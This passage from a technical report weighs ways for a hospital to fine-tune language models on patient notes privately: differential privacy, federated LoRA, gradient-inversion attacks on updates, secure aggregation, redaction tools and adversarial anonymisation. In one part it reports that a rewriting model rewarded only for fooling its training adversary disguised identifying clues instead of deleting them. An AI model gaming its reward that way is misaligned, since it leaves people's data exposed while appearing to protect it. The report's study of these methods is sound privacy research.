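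The limit on the model's accuracy rises as more notes mention the reaction, from 9% with three notes to 44% with five. The model could be right more than half the time only with at least six notes. Accuracy in real training is well below these limits.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact has to recur in practice for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a country that does not exist, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 training passes. They counted a fact as learned once the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without noise, one mention per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 mentions per pass, or 900 over the whole run. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of the facts, even with 60 mentions per pass.

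The hospital should not apply these thresholds directly, because the training set had only about 580 sentences per pass, in batches of 64. At ε = 13, the noise-to-batch ratio was therefore about eleven times that of the hospital's example run. With 50,000 notes, a fact would probably need fewer mentions, but the pattern agrees with the theory.

The privacy unit matters a lot for rare diseases, because a patient-level guarantee treats forty notes about one patient as a single record. Among the 3,571 patients in the earlier example, a disease that affects one person in 2,000 would have about two cases. If a fact appears only in those two patients' notes, training on them at the same μ per patient could raise the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to at most 2.8%.

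If the base model has learned about the disease from public text such as medical textbooks, it starts with a much better chance of answering correctly and mostly keeps it after private fine-tuning, as GPT-J did on its old articles. The loss affects knowledge that exists only in the hospital's own files, such as a new side effect or a local cluster of cases.

Tahera and colleagues recommend adaptive noise, which varies during training, to protect patients while preserving information about rare diseases. Ramesh and colleagues tried one such scheme, which adds less noise to the parameters that seem most important. It scored 33.5 on the AI articles at ε = 16, compared with 33.8 for ordinary DP-SGD. They also found a gap in its privacy proof, because the least noisy parameters leak the most and the scheme chooses them using the private gradients. Any scheme with a valid guarantee has the same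 limit on how much a model can learn about a fact found in only one record, wherever it adds the noise.

### Unequal losses across groups

The same reasoning applies to groups of people. A small group adds little to each update, but the noise is the same size whatever the size of the group. Clipping can make this worse because it shortens the longest gradients, which often come from records that the model fits badly.

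Measured effects are mixed. In Dadsetan and colleagues' experiment, private training widened the gap in recall (the share of correct codes that the model found) between male and female patients by more than 3%. Neither sex is a small group, so size alone does not explain this. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* that private fine-tuning can make it harder for a model to tell positive from negative examples involving protected groups. The size of this effect depended on the make-up of the dataset as well as on ε.

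*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy, with two non-private Gemma models. VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotypes in tests of which of two similar sentences a model assigned a higher probability. This advantage did not carry over reliably to the text it wrote, its answers to questions or its predictions about people's income and credit. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common because it reduced the influence of the rarer examples that contradict a stereotype.

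The clinical experiments provide little evidence about rare diseases. Dufour and Duncan found that scores tended to fall for less common codes, but at ε = 6 macro-F1 dropped by 40% and micro-F1 by 42%, so the less common codes did not lose a larger share overall. But all 50 codes were common, averaging about 4,000 notes each. Neither their experiment nor Dadsetan and colleagues' tested a diagnosis with only a handful of patients, where the theory predicts the largest loss.

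## Experiments with federated fine-tuning across hospitals and devices

A private model can learn almost nothing about a rare disease from one hospital's two cases, but federated learning could let ten such hospitals train a shared model on twenty cases.

### One round of training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, built a system of this kind, called Fed-MedLoRA, to find medical facts in clinical notes. A central server and all the hospitals start with the same frozen model, which has eight billion parameters. Each round then has four steps:

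1. The server sends the current LoRA matrices, A and B, to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the matrices on its own notes.
3. Each hospital sends its new A and B back.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more notes.

This is federated averaging, which dates from 2017. The original version sends the whole model back and forth, about 30 gigabytes each way for a model this size. The LoRA matrices take up about 0.16 gigabytes, and training them needs a chip with 14 gigabytes of memory, which a hospital can buy from an ordinary shop.

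The notes never leave the hospitals, so there is no central database to steal. But the updates depend on the notes, and whoever runs the server can study those updates. The finished model was also trained on every hospital's notes, so anyone who can use it can try the same membership inference and extraction attacks as on any other fine-tuned model.

Averaging A and B separately can also distort what the hospitals have learned, because LoRA changes the model by the product of the two matrices. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one hospital ends the round with A = B = 1 and another with A = B = −1. Both have changed the model by 1, but the averages are 0, so the combined adapter changes nothing. The distortion is rarely this severe in real training, because all the hospitals start each round from the same matrices. In Chen, Ji and colleagues' *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), the server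 multiplies each site's matrices together before averaging, which avoids the problem.

### Accuracy without noise

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the system on two tasks. In entity extraction, the model marks each problem, treatment, test and drug in a note. In relation extraction, it also links them to details, such as a drug's dose. A second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, gives more weight to hospitals whose matrices do well on five sample notes that the server holds. The table shows F1 scores on MIMIC-III notes for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The second site's notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports.

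| Training | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| One site's notes | 0.797 | 0.589 |
| Fed-MedLoRA | 0.841 | 0.799 |
| Fed-MedLoRA+ | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| Both sites' notes in one place | 0.852 | 0.863 |

The paper's discussion describes the rise from 0.589 to 0.831 as a gain in entity extraction, but its results table shows it was in relation extraction. Entity extraction improved by less than five points.

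Even the gain for relations probably overstates what a hospital would get by joining. The one-site score averages the scores of the sites' models, so it includes a model trained only on MTSamples and tested on MIMIC-III notes. A hospital that trained a model on its own notes and used it on its own patients would probably score higher than 0.589. The training sets were also tiny, with 25 documents from MIMIC-III and 96 from MTSamples. A hospital with 50,000 notes has less to gain from partners.

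Federated fine-tuning most clearly benefits a hospital that has no labelled notes. Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model across three sites and tested it on 291 sentences from four patient records at Yale New Haven Health. It scored 0.730 on entities, compared with 0.397 for the same model without fine-tuning and 0.733 for one fine-tuned on all three sites' notes in one place.

They also trained a model with one billion parameters on the same data, divided at random among more and more simulated sites. With up to five sites, federated training nearly matched training in one place. With ten, it was 3.9 points behind on entities and 7.5 on relations.

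None of these scores comes from training with differential privacy. The researchers separately tested clipping each hospital's matrices to a length C and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01C. F1 fell by about 5% at the highest setting. They claim no formal privacy guarantee for this method and ran no attacks against it. Even at the highest setting, a hospital's data can move a clipped matrix by at least C, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, so μ is at least 100. By the Gaussian formula, ε is at least about 5,400 for one matrix in one round.

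### When sites hold very different text

Adding a third hospital to Fed-MedLoRA+ made it worse on MIMIC-III notes. For a Llama model, the relation score fell from 0.860 with two sites to 0.771 with three. When the notes were pooled for training, the score fell much less, from 0.867 to 0.851. Pooled training can mix text from all the hospitals in every batch. In federated training, each hospital's matrices drift towards its own notes between rounds, and averaging them gives a compromise between the hospitals.

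Chen and colleagues tested this with sites that had even less in common. One held Chinese medical licensing questions, another US ones, and a third questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The smallest site had about 10,000 training questions. The next table compares the federated model's accuracy on each site's own test questions with that of the model the site trained alone.

| Base model | Test questions | Site's own model (%) | Federated model (%) |
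|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | US | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Indian | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indian | 56.4 | 55.2 |

In four of the six cases, the site would have done slightly better on its own. The federated model's advantage is that it does reasonably well on all three exams. With a smaller Qwen model, its accuracy on its worst exam was 46.4%, compared with 44.7% for the best single-site model. Chen and colleagues also found that the averaged model can be worse than the best single-site model after the first round, because the three sites' matrices have moved in different directions. Later rounds bring the matrices closer together.

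### Rebuilding text from updates

A server can use an update to recover the text that produced it, which researchers call gradient inversion. A unit in a neural network layer multiplies a token's vector by a set of weights and adds a number called the bias. During training, the gradient for the bias is some number g, and the gradient for the weights is the token's vector times g. If a hospital sends a weight gradient of (0.2, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.1, the server can divide the first by the second to get the token's exact vector, (2, 5), and then look up which token has that vector.

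A normal batch is harder to attack because many tokens contribute to the same unit, so the division gives a blend of their vectors. To avoid this, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, assumed a malicious server that alters the model before sending it out. The server inserts a layer of 1,000 units with different thresholds where the token vectors enter the model. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units then isolates the tokens that fall between two thresholds.

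In a simulation, six hospitals trained a small model, with 13.4 million parameters, on discharge summaries and radiology reports cut into pieces of 32 tokens. The server rebuilt between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly. Larger batches lowered the rate only a little, from 42% with 64 pieces per batch to 37% with 256 on discharge summaries.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, affected which words leaked. The researchers listed 1,440 medical terms from 100 discharge summaries and counted how many appeared in the rebuilt text. The server recovered 18.1% of them with the tokenizer from RadBERT, a radiology model, 12.5% with GPT-2's and 9.4% with LLaMA-2's. RadBERT's tokenizer has a single token for "pneumothorax", so one correct match reveals the whole word, while GPT-2's splits it into several pieces that the attack must all recover in order. The recovery rates for whole sentences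 were almost the same with RadBERT's and GPT-2's tokenizers, so a hospital that checked only sentences would miss the difference.

These percentages are rough. When the researchers repeated the experiment, one of the sentence rates came out at 65% instead of 42%. The extra layer can separate at most 1,000 vectors, while a batch of 256 pieces has 8,192 tokens, so the 37% must depend on words recurring in the batch. The hospitals in the experiment used no defences. A real hospital could notice the extra layer, which makes the model 1.4% larger, by comparing the model it receives with a published copy.

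Sending only LoRA matrices does not prevent these attacks, because the gradient of A is a compressed mixture of the same token vectors. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) recovers short texts, such as film-review snippets, from adapter updates. The recovered text scored over 99 out of 100 on word overlap, for models as large as Qwen2.5-7B. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that still works when the LoRA matrices have a rank of only 4. In one example, it recovered every word of a news item about business-card software.

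Longer texts and larger batches are harder to attack, but newer methods are getting better at attacking them. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier attacks in those conditions. *TIGER* (2026) points out that some older attacks are sensitive to small numerical changes, so their failure may make federated learning look safer than it is.

Fed-MedLoRA's design may offer some protection. Parampottupadam and colleagues gave their server the gradient from a single batch, whereas a hospital in Fed-MedLoRA goes through its notes twice before sending its update. The update combines the effects of many batches, which probably makes individual sentences harder to recover but sets no limit on what the update reveals.

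### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second hospitals share 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 90, they send:

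- First hospital: 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
- Second hospital: 7 − 50 + 90 = 47
- Third hospital: 1 − 20 − 90 = −109

The secret numbers cancel in the total, which is 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that the masked values reveal nothing about the updates.

Secure aggregation blocks attacks that need one hospital's update, but the sum of the updates and the finished model can still reveal text. With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. As designed, Fed-MedLoRA+ can't use secure aggregation, because its server has to test each hospital's matrices separately to decide how much weight to give them.

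### Who adds the noise

Differential privacy can limit what the updates and the finished model reveal, but the guarantee depends on who adds the noise and who the attacker is. With central noise, the hospitals send exact updates and the server adds noise to the total. This protects patients from anyone who sees only the averaged model, but not from the server. With local noise, each hospital adds noise before it sends anything, which also protects patients from the server. A hospital can do this by training with DP-SGD or by adding noise to its trained LoRA matrices, as in *DP-FedLoRA* (2025).

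Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each add noise once to their updates, enough for ε = 8 against the server at δ = 10^-5. This corresponds to μ = 1.67, so Mrs Alder's note can shift her hospital's update by at most 1.67 standard deviations of the noise. An outsider sees only the average of the ten updates. Because the noise is independent, its sum has a standard deviation √10 times that of one hospital's noise, but her note still affects only one update. Her μ against the outsider is 1.67/√10 = 0.53, and ε is about 2.1.

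*DP-FedLoRA* uses the standard formula for Gaussian noise, in which S is the most that one record can change the update:

σ = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here σ is the actual standard deviation of the noise. Since ε is inversely proportional to σ, n hospitals with a budget of ε against the server have about ε/√n against outsiders. The formula holds only for ε below 1. For larger budgets, the exact Gaussian calculation gives a budget against outsiders smaller than ε/√n, as the table shows for ε = 8 against the server.

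| Hospitals | ε against outsiders, by the ε/√n rule | ε against outsiders, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The ten hospitals could correctly report an ε of either 8 or 2.1 for the same training run, so neither number means much unless they also say whom the guarantee protects against. Cyffers warns that competing for a small ε encourages researchers to assume more trust than they should. The hospitals also need protection from each other, and each can subtract its own noise. With two hospitals, each is therefore protected from the other only at an ε of 8. If one hospital has most of the notes, and so most of the weight in the average, the others' noise hides little of its update.

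Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. For ε = 8 against outsiders alone, a trusted server could add as much noise to the total as one hospital adds in the example, and the average would have 3.2 times less noise. Combining local noise with secure aggregation gives the same accuracy without a trusted server. Each hospital adds only 1/√10 as much noise as in the example, and the server sees only the total, which has enough noise for ε = 8. But if the secure aggregation failed and the server saw the separate updates, ε would be about 36.

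Privacy losses also add up over rounds. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) proves this for a system in which each site trains privately and shares its model's answers to public questions. Its simple rule adds the ε of each round, so three rounds at ε = 8 total 24. If the noise is Gaussian and each hospital adds it once per round, the exact total is about 16.

The appropriate privacy guarantee differs between phones and hospitals. All the text on a phone usually belongs to one person, so noise that hides the phone's whole update protects that person, and keyboard makers use this approach in production. A hospital's update covers thousands of patients. Hiding the whole hospital would take far more noise than protecting any single patient requires, so researchers working with hospitals usually protect single records. This brings back the problem of patients with many notes and adds the problem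 of patients with notes at more than one hospital.

### Accuracy with noise

Noise also makes the problem of averaging A and B worse, because the model multiplies the two noisy matrices together. Training only one of them avoids this but limits what the model can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) aims to avoid both problems with a method called FedASK. It did up to 11.5% better than other methods on a test of general knowledge with a seven-billion-parameter model, and up to 46% better on arithmetic problems with a larger one. The method in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) selects which of the two matrices to update in each layer and round. This raised accuracy by up to 7.5 points on GLUE with strict privacy budgets and sites that held different data.

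These are the best gains over other private methods, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost to the noise. The choice of method also matters less as the privacy budget grows. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compares four methods on RoBERTa-Base. Its own method led on all four GLUE tasks at ε = 1, but the gap was smaller at ε = 3. On SST-2, lowering ε from 3 to 1 required raising the noise multiplier from 0.36 to 1.0.

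In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Gounley and Hanson (2026) measured how much the noise added for privacy reduced performance. They divided 45,000 medical abstracts from PubMed among 20 simulated sites and assumed that only some sites had the computing power to fine-tune a model. Those sites jointly fine-tuned GPT-2 Large using DP-SGD, and the model then generated synthetic abstracts on set topics. The other sites used each of their real abstracts to vote for the most similar synthetic abstracts on the same topic. The sites added noise to the vote counts, and the server kept each synthetic abstract with a probability that depended on its votes. Sha and colleagues used a similar vote to choose synthetic text at a single organisation.

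To measure the quality of the synthetic abstracts, the researchers trained a classifier on them and tested how well it identified real abstracts about chemicals and drugs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Sites that fine-tuned | No noise, no voting | ε = 8, no voting | ε = 8, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.646 | – | 0.646 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.667 | 0.622 | 0.803 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.879 | 0.640 | 0.843 |

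With eight sites and no voting, noise erased the gain from fine-tuning. The model scored 0.640, compared with 0.646 for a model without fine-tuning. Voting recovered most of the loss. It brings in data from the sites that did not train, and noise probably harms a vote count less than it harms the gradients of a large model. But voting didn't help the untuned model on this task, presumably because few of its abstracts were worth choosing.

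Only the private figure in the one-site row (0.803, against 0.667 without privacy) includes votes from the other 19 sites, so the comparison does not show that private training beats ordinary training. Topic classification is also a lenient test, since an abstract can be clearly about drugs and still name the wrong drug. The loss of factual accuracy that Ramesh and colleagues measured would not show up in these scores.

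Differences between sites reduced accuracy much more. With two sites fine-tuning at ε = 8, accuracy after voting was 0.810 when all sites held similar abstracts. It fell to 0.566 when the two had abstracts on only two of the five topics, people and healthcare. Without noise, accuracy in the second case was 0.684, so noise accounts for about half of the fall. A group of hospitals can expect a loss of this kind if only its large teaching hospitals have the resources to train, because their patients differ from those of small clinics.

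### Does keeping the notes local satisfy privacy law?

Some people support federated learning as a way to comply with privacy law. *Federated learning*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between health regulators, argues that the method supports compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Sensitive data stays on local servers and only model updates leave them, which lowers the risk of breaches. The paper adds that every participant still needs its own legal basis for using the data.

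For *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (2024), Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in 2021, seven in federated learning and seven in the GDPR. The experts agreed that federated learning serves two of the law's principles well, because the server receives only what it needs and nobody has to store a second copy of the data. Several also said that it stops people from reusing data for other purposes, because the hospitals approve each use. One expert objected that this holds only with differential privacy, since the model may memorise the data. Six of the seven experts in each field had no experience with the other.

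These are good reasons to prefer federated learning to copying everyone's notes into one database, but they don't show that the updates are anonymous and so outside the GDPR. The law's test is whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and attacks that rebuild text from updates make this hard to rule out. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Jacquemin, 2026) cites recent legal reviews which conclude that updates will often still count as personal data. The status of the final averaged model is less certain. The EU's highest court has held that pseudonymised data, such as records with codes in place of names, might not count as personal for an organisation that lacks the information needed to identify people.

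Jacquemin concludes that federated learning alone is not enough to protect health data. Some projects that claim to comply with the law combine it with other protections, such as the differential privacy and secure aggregation used in *A federated learning-based privacy-preserving image processing framework for brain tumor detection*.

Hospitals that jointly decide what a model is for and how to train it may be jointly responsible for the data under the GDPR, possibly along with whoever runs the server. If so, they have to agree on who answers patients who ask what happened to their records. In most cases they will also need to formally assess the risks to patients, which Jacquemin warns are greatest for small datasets and rare diseases.

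## Experiments with suppressing identifying attributes

Attribute suppression aims to hide identifying information, either by training the model to conceal whom a note is about or by editing the notes before training. Federated learning leaves that information in the notes and changes only where hospitals keep them. Attribute suppression provides no ε, so the evidence for it consists of attacks that performed poorly.

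### Training against an adversary

A language model turns the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and predicts the next word from that. If the hidden state for an email reveals who wrote it, the model has learned something specific to that writer. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, trained a second network, the adversary, to name the author from the last hidden state. At the same time they trained the language model to defeat it, by minimising

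L = L_utility + λ · L_privacy.

L_utility is the usual error in predicting the next word, and λ sets the weight on privacy. The privacy loss is

L_privacy = −(1/M) · Σ ln p(c), summed over all M authors,

where p(c) is the probability that the adversary gives to author c. The loss is lowest when every author gets the same probability. With four authors, it is 1.39 for an even guess and 3.46 if the adversary gives 97% to one author and 1% to each of the others. A simpler loss would only push down the probability of the right author. But the hidden state could then still contain enough to rule that author out, which is also information.

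The researchers trained a small, older language model with 55 million parameters on 60,000 samples of corporate email from 100 users. They planted 14 canaries per user, each a made-up secret of five random words, and repeated them between 1 and 50 times. They then measured exposure, which rises as the model ranks a canary higher among all possible five-word sequences and so becomes more likely to reveal it.

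A model that has learned less also memorises less, so they compared models with similar perplexity. At a perplexity of about 69, the adversarially trained model had lower exposure than a DP-SGD model for canaries repeated more than nine times, and about the same exposure for rarer ones. A phrase that one person repeats and nobody else uses is a strong clue to the author, so the privacy loss probably acts most on such phrases.

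DP-SGD was a weak baseline here. It added so little noise that ε was practically infinite, and lowering ε to about 7 raised perplexity to 650. The privacy guarantee covered all of a user's data, which requires far more than the 100 users in the experiment. The unprotected model had the highest exposure, but it also had a much better perplexity, 51, so the comparison was unequal. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training limits memorisation about as well as clipping with almost no noise, and sometimes better.

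Adversarial training also took 6% longer than ordinary training, while DP-SGD took 16 times as long with the software of the time. The new methods spread the loss of accuracy more evenly across users. Their rise in perplexity differed by 7 points between the five users with the most emails and the five with the fewest, compared with 29 points for DP-SGD.

A hospital would have to label each note by patient instead of author, because doctors write the notes but patients need the protection. With one label for each of 50,000 patients, the adversary would have about 51 million parameters, nearly as many as the language model in the experiment. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no adversary. It pulls together the hidden states of texts by different people and pushes apart those of texts by the same person. Training took 80% longer than usual, but the model's size did not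 grow with the number of people.

### Redacting names and numbers

Editing the notes before training is simpler, and the hospital can then fine-tune as usual. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, so the notes can stay at the hospital. It marks eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each marked passage with a placeholder.

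de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, list the preparation of training text among its uses but warn against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity. On a large synthetic benchmark it found 98% of the personal details. Even that rate leaves gaps when a patient has many notes. If the filter misses Mrs Alder's name in 2% of notes, and she has forty, there is a 55% chance that her name survives in at least one. This assumes that the misses are independent. If the filter fails because her surname is unusual, it may fail in all forty.

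The filter does worse on medical text. On a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, it found about 80% of the labelled tokens, and only 41% of the tokens it marked were labelled. Some of these false alarms occur because the dataset labels only the details of the person asking the question. After de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of the training examples, both figures rose to 96%. A hospital could do the same with a hand-labelled sample of its notes.

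*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the released version of the filter on 32 benchmarks. Its F1 on the medical consultations was 0.464, better than an older open tool but well below GPT-4o's 0.702. Names and addresses were the hardest categories, and scores for names in Arabic or Cyrillic script were close to zero. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools that remove clues to race from case files before a charging decision. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases, compared with 22.8% for a tool that used GPT-5.4.

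Redaction also removes information that the model needs. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks a product's launch date in a project email, although the date identifies nobody. In a patient's notes, dates show the order in which symptoms appeared.

The larger gap is that the eight categories omit other details that could identify a patient. A rare occupation, for example, stays in the note.

### Rewriting until the guesses fail

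Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give an example of such a clue from social media. Someone mentions walking past the "left shark" event after final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, so the writer probably lived in Glendale, Arizona. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, uses language models to find and remove clues like this:

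1. An adversary model reads the text and guesses a fixed list of traits, giving its reasons.
2. An editor model receives the guesses and reasons, and changes the passages behind them.
3. The adversary reads only the new version and guesses again.

The loop ends when the adversary has no guesses left or after a set number of rounds.

*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) uses the example sentence "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" A redaction tool leaves it unchanged because it contains no name or number, but an adversary would guess from "debugging" and "faulty code" that the writer is a software developer. Some editors changed "faulty code" to "glitches", which still suggests a technical job, so another round of editing would be needed. The paper's system, SEAL, produced "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!",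 which removes the clue to the writer's occupation but also loses the joke.

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after redaction with a commercial Microsoft tool. After three rounds with GPT-4 as both adversary and editor, it guessed 45.3%. An editor working without the adversary's feedback was still about ten points worse after five rounds. In a separate test on synthetic texts, 50 people rated how well the meaning survived, giving the loop 0.73 out of 1 and the Microsoft tool 0.47.

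Using GPT-4 means sending the private text to an outside company, which a hospital wants to avoid. SEAL is an eight-billion-parameter model that runs on the owner's machine and acts as both adversary and editor. Kim and colleagues trained it on examples that GPT-4o had produced from the comments of invented people. In three rounds, it cut the share of GPT-4's guesses that were correct from 62.5% to 26.3% on comments by other invented people.

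*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) replaces the last stage of SEAL's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of each text. A frozen copy scores each version by how many traits it can still guess, how confident it is and how much of the meaning survives, and training favours the highest-scoring versions. The table gives the results when GLM-5, a recent Chinese model, both guesses the traits and judges how much meaning survives. The harder texts reveal traits through context instead of keywords.

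| Method | Correct guesses, ordinary comments | Meaning kept | Correct guesses, harder texts | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft redaction | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, best trade-off | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| GRASP, best trade-off | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
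| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

On ordinary comments, SEAL and GRASP perform almost equally well at their best trade-offs between privacy and meaning. GRASP can make guesses about the writer's attributes less accurate, but doing so loses some of the text's meaning. On the harder texts, the loop with Claude had a slightly better overall score.

The averages also hide large differences between traits. GRASP's most private version cut correct guesses of occupation from 57.8% to 8.3%, but guesses of income only from 56.1% to 53.6%. Yet Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh illustrate its strengths with an example about income, in which "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" became "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live". Correct guesses of gender fell to 25%, which is below chance. The attacker may often have declined to answer, so one that always guessed would probably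 be right more often.

These experiments score the rewritten text, not a model trained on it, so they don't measure how much worse the hospital's discharge letters would be. There is reason to expect a real loss, because GRASP's score for not inventing content fell to 0.65 in the most private version, and an invented symptom in a note would teach the model false medicine. Staab and colleagues suggest that plain masking suits patient records better because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Rewriting is also slow on local hardware. At GRASP's 13.8 seconds per comment, one round over 50,000 texts would take eight days on a single chip, and notes are longer than comments.

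### What a new adversary can recover

A model trained against an adversary may learn to hide a trait from that adversary without removing it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic traits, until the adversary did no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier on the finished model's representations of the same texts, and it predicted the traits well above chance across several tasks, traits and datasets. They advised against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

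*Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues including Elazar, later weakened this result. It found that the new classifier did poorly on fresh samples, even from the same domain, because it had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. This eases the concern that the model encodes gender or age in general, but it does less to ease the privacy concern, because an attacker who already knows the traits of some patients in the training data could use the same correlations to guess the traits of the others.

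An attacker may not need many known examples either. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) identified who wrote a sentence from its vector representation, choosing among hundreds of candidates with 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. Adversarial training was a partial defence, reducing this kind of inference by 80% with a small loss of accuracy.

Rewritten text has the same weakness in principle. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tried rewarding their editor only when the training adversary guessed wrong. They report that the editor then disguised clues instead of deleting them, and that the stronger attacker used for testing recovered some. On the harder texts, that attacker was right 43.0% of the time after two rounds of editing with this reward, compared with 37.7% after three rounds with the standard version. After three rounds each, the figures are 39.5%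 and 37.7%, which is weak evidence for their explanation.

The measured risk depends on the attacker, even when the text is unedited. On the same 500 harder texts, GPT-4 correctly guessed 84.6% of the traits in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and GLM-5 correctly guessed 78.1% in Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their test guarantees nothing against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. A hospital cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded, so its notes must also be protected against future attackers.

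Suppression also covers only the traits on its list. SEAL and GRASP handle age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth, but not health. Adding health to GRASP would require new training examples and retraining. A hospital could hardly put health on the list, since a model that drafts discharge letters has to learn about diseases. Suppression can at most break the link between a disease and a person. Some links to a person are also too general to edit out. After three rounds of Staab and colleagues' loop, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%.

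### Combining suppression with noise

Supporters of suppression can reply that it addresses the harm people fear, which is that someone will connect a name with an illness. A note-level ε does not measure the risk to a mother whose HIV status appears in her child's record, whereas redaction can remove her name along with the child's. Simpler forms of suppression also need little computing power, and the hospital can combine suppression with added noise.

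Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, tested one such combination, called CAPE, on customer reviews. CAPE adds random noise to the model's representation of a review and also trains the model against an adversary. The main model predicted the star rating, while an attacker tried to predict the reviewer's gender, country and age group from the representation. Across the methods they compared, the attacker's success fell by up to 40% in relative terms. Noise alone could seriously harm rating prediction, and they preferred the combination because it reduced this harm.

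CAPE's stated budget of ε = 0.1, however, greatly understates the possible privacy loss. Plant and colleagues scale each number in the representation to between 0 and 1, then set the noise as if a different review could change all the numbers by at most 1 in total. But each number can change by up to 1, so for a representation of 768 numbers, a common length, the guarantee is only ε ≈ 77. The measured fall in the attacker's success is still valid, but the formal guarantee adds almost no further assurance of privacy.

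The hospital can get a valid privacy guarantee by redacting the notes and then fine-tuning with DP-SGD. If the filter handles each note separately, removing one original note removes exactly one redacted note, so the ε from the privacy accountant still holds for the original notes. Redaction protects names that appear in many notes, where a note-level guarantee is weakest, and the noise limits what the model can reveal about details the filter missed.

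This stops being true if the hospital fine-tunes the filter on its own notes, and the results on medical text are a reason to do so. Each of those notes then influences how the filter edits the others, which the privacy accounting does not include. The hospital can avoid the problem by fine-tuning the filter on synthetic notes, or by training it with DP-SGD too and adding the two privacy losses.

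## Experiments with distillation and synthetic text

A hospital that redacts its notes still trains the released model on the redacted notes. With distillation or synthetic text, the released model trains only on the output of another model, which the hospital does not release. The privacy this gives depends on whether the hospital adds noise during the process.

### Teachers that vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a design called PATE. It has four steps:

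1. Split the private records into separate slices and train one teacher model on each.
2. Show all the teachers the same public text and count their votes for each label.
3. Add random noise to each count and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Train a student on the public texts with these labels. Release the student and keep the teachers.

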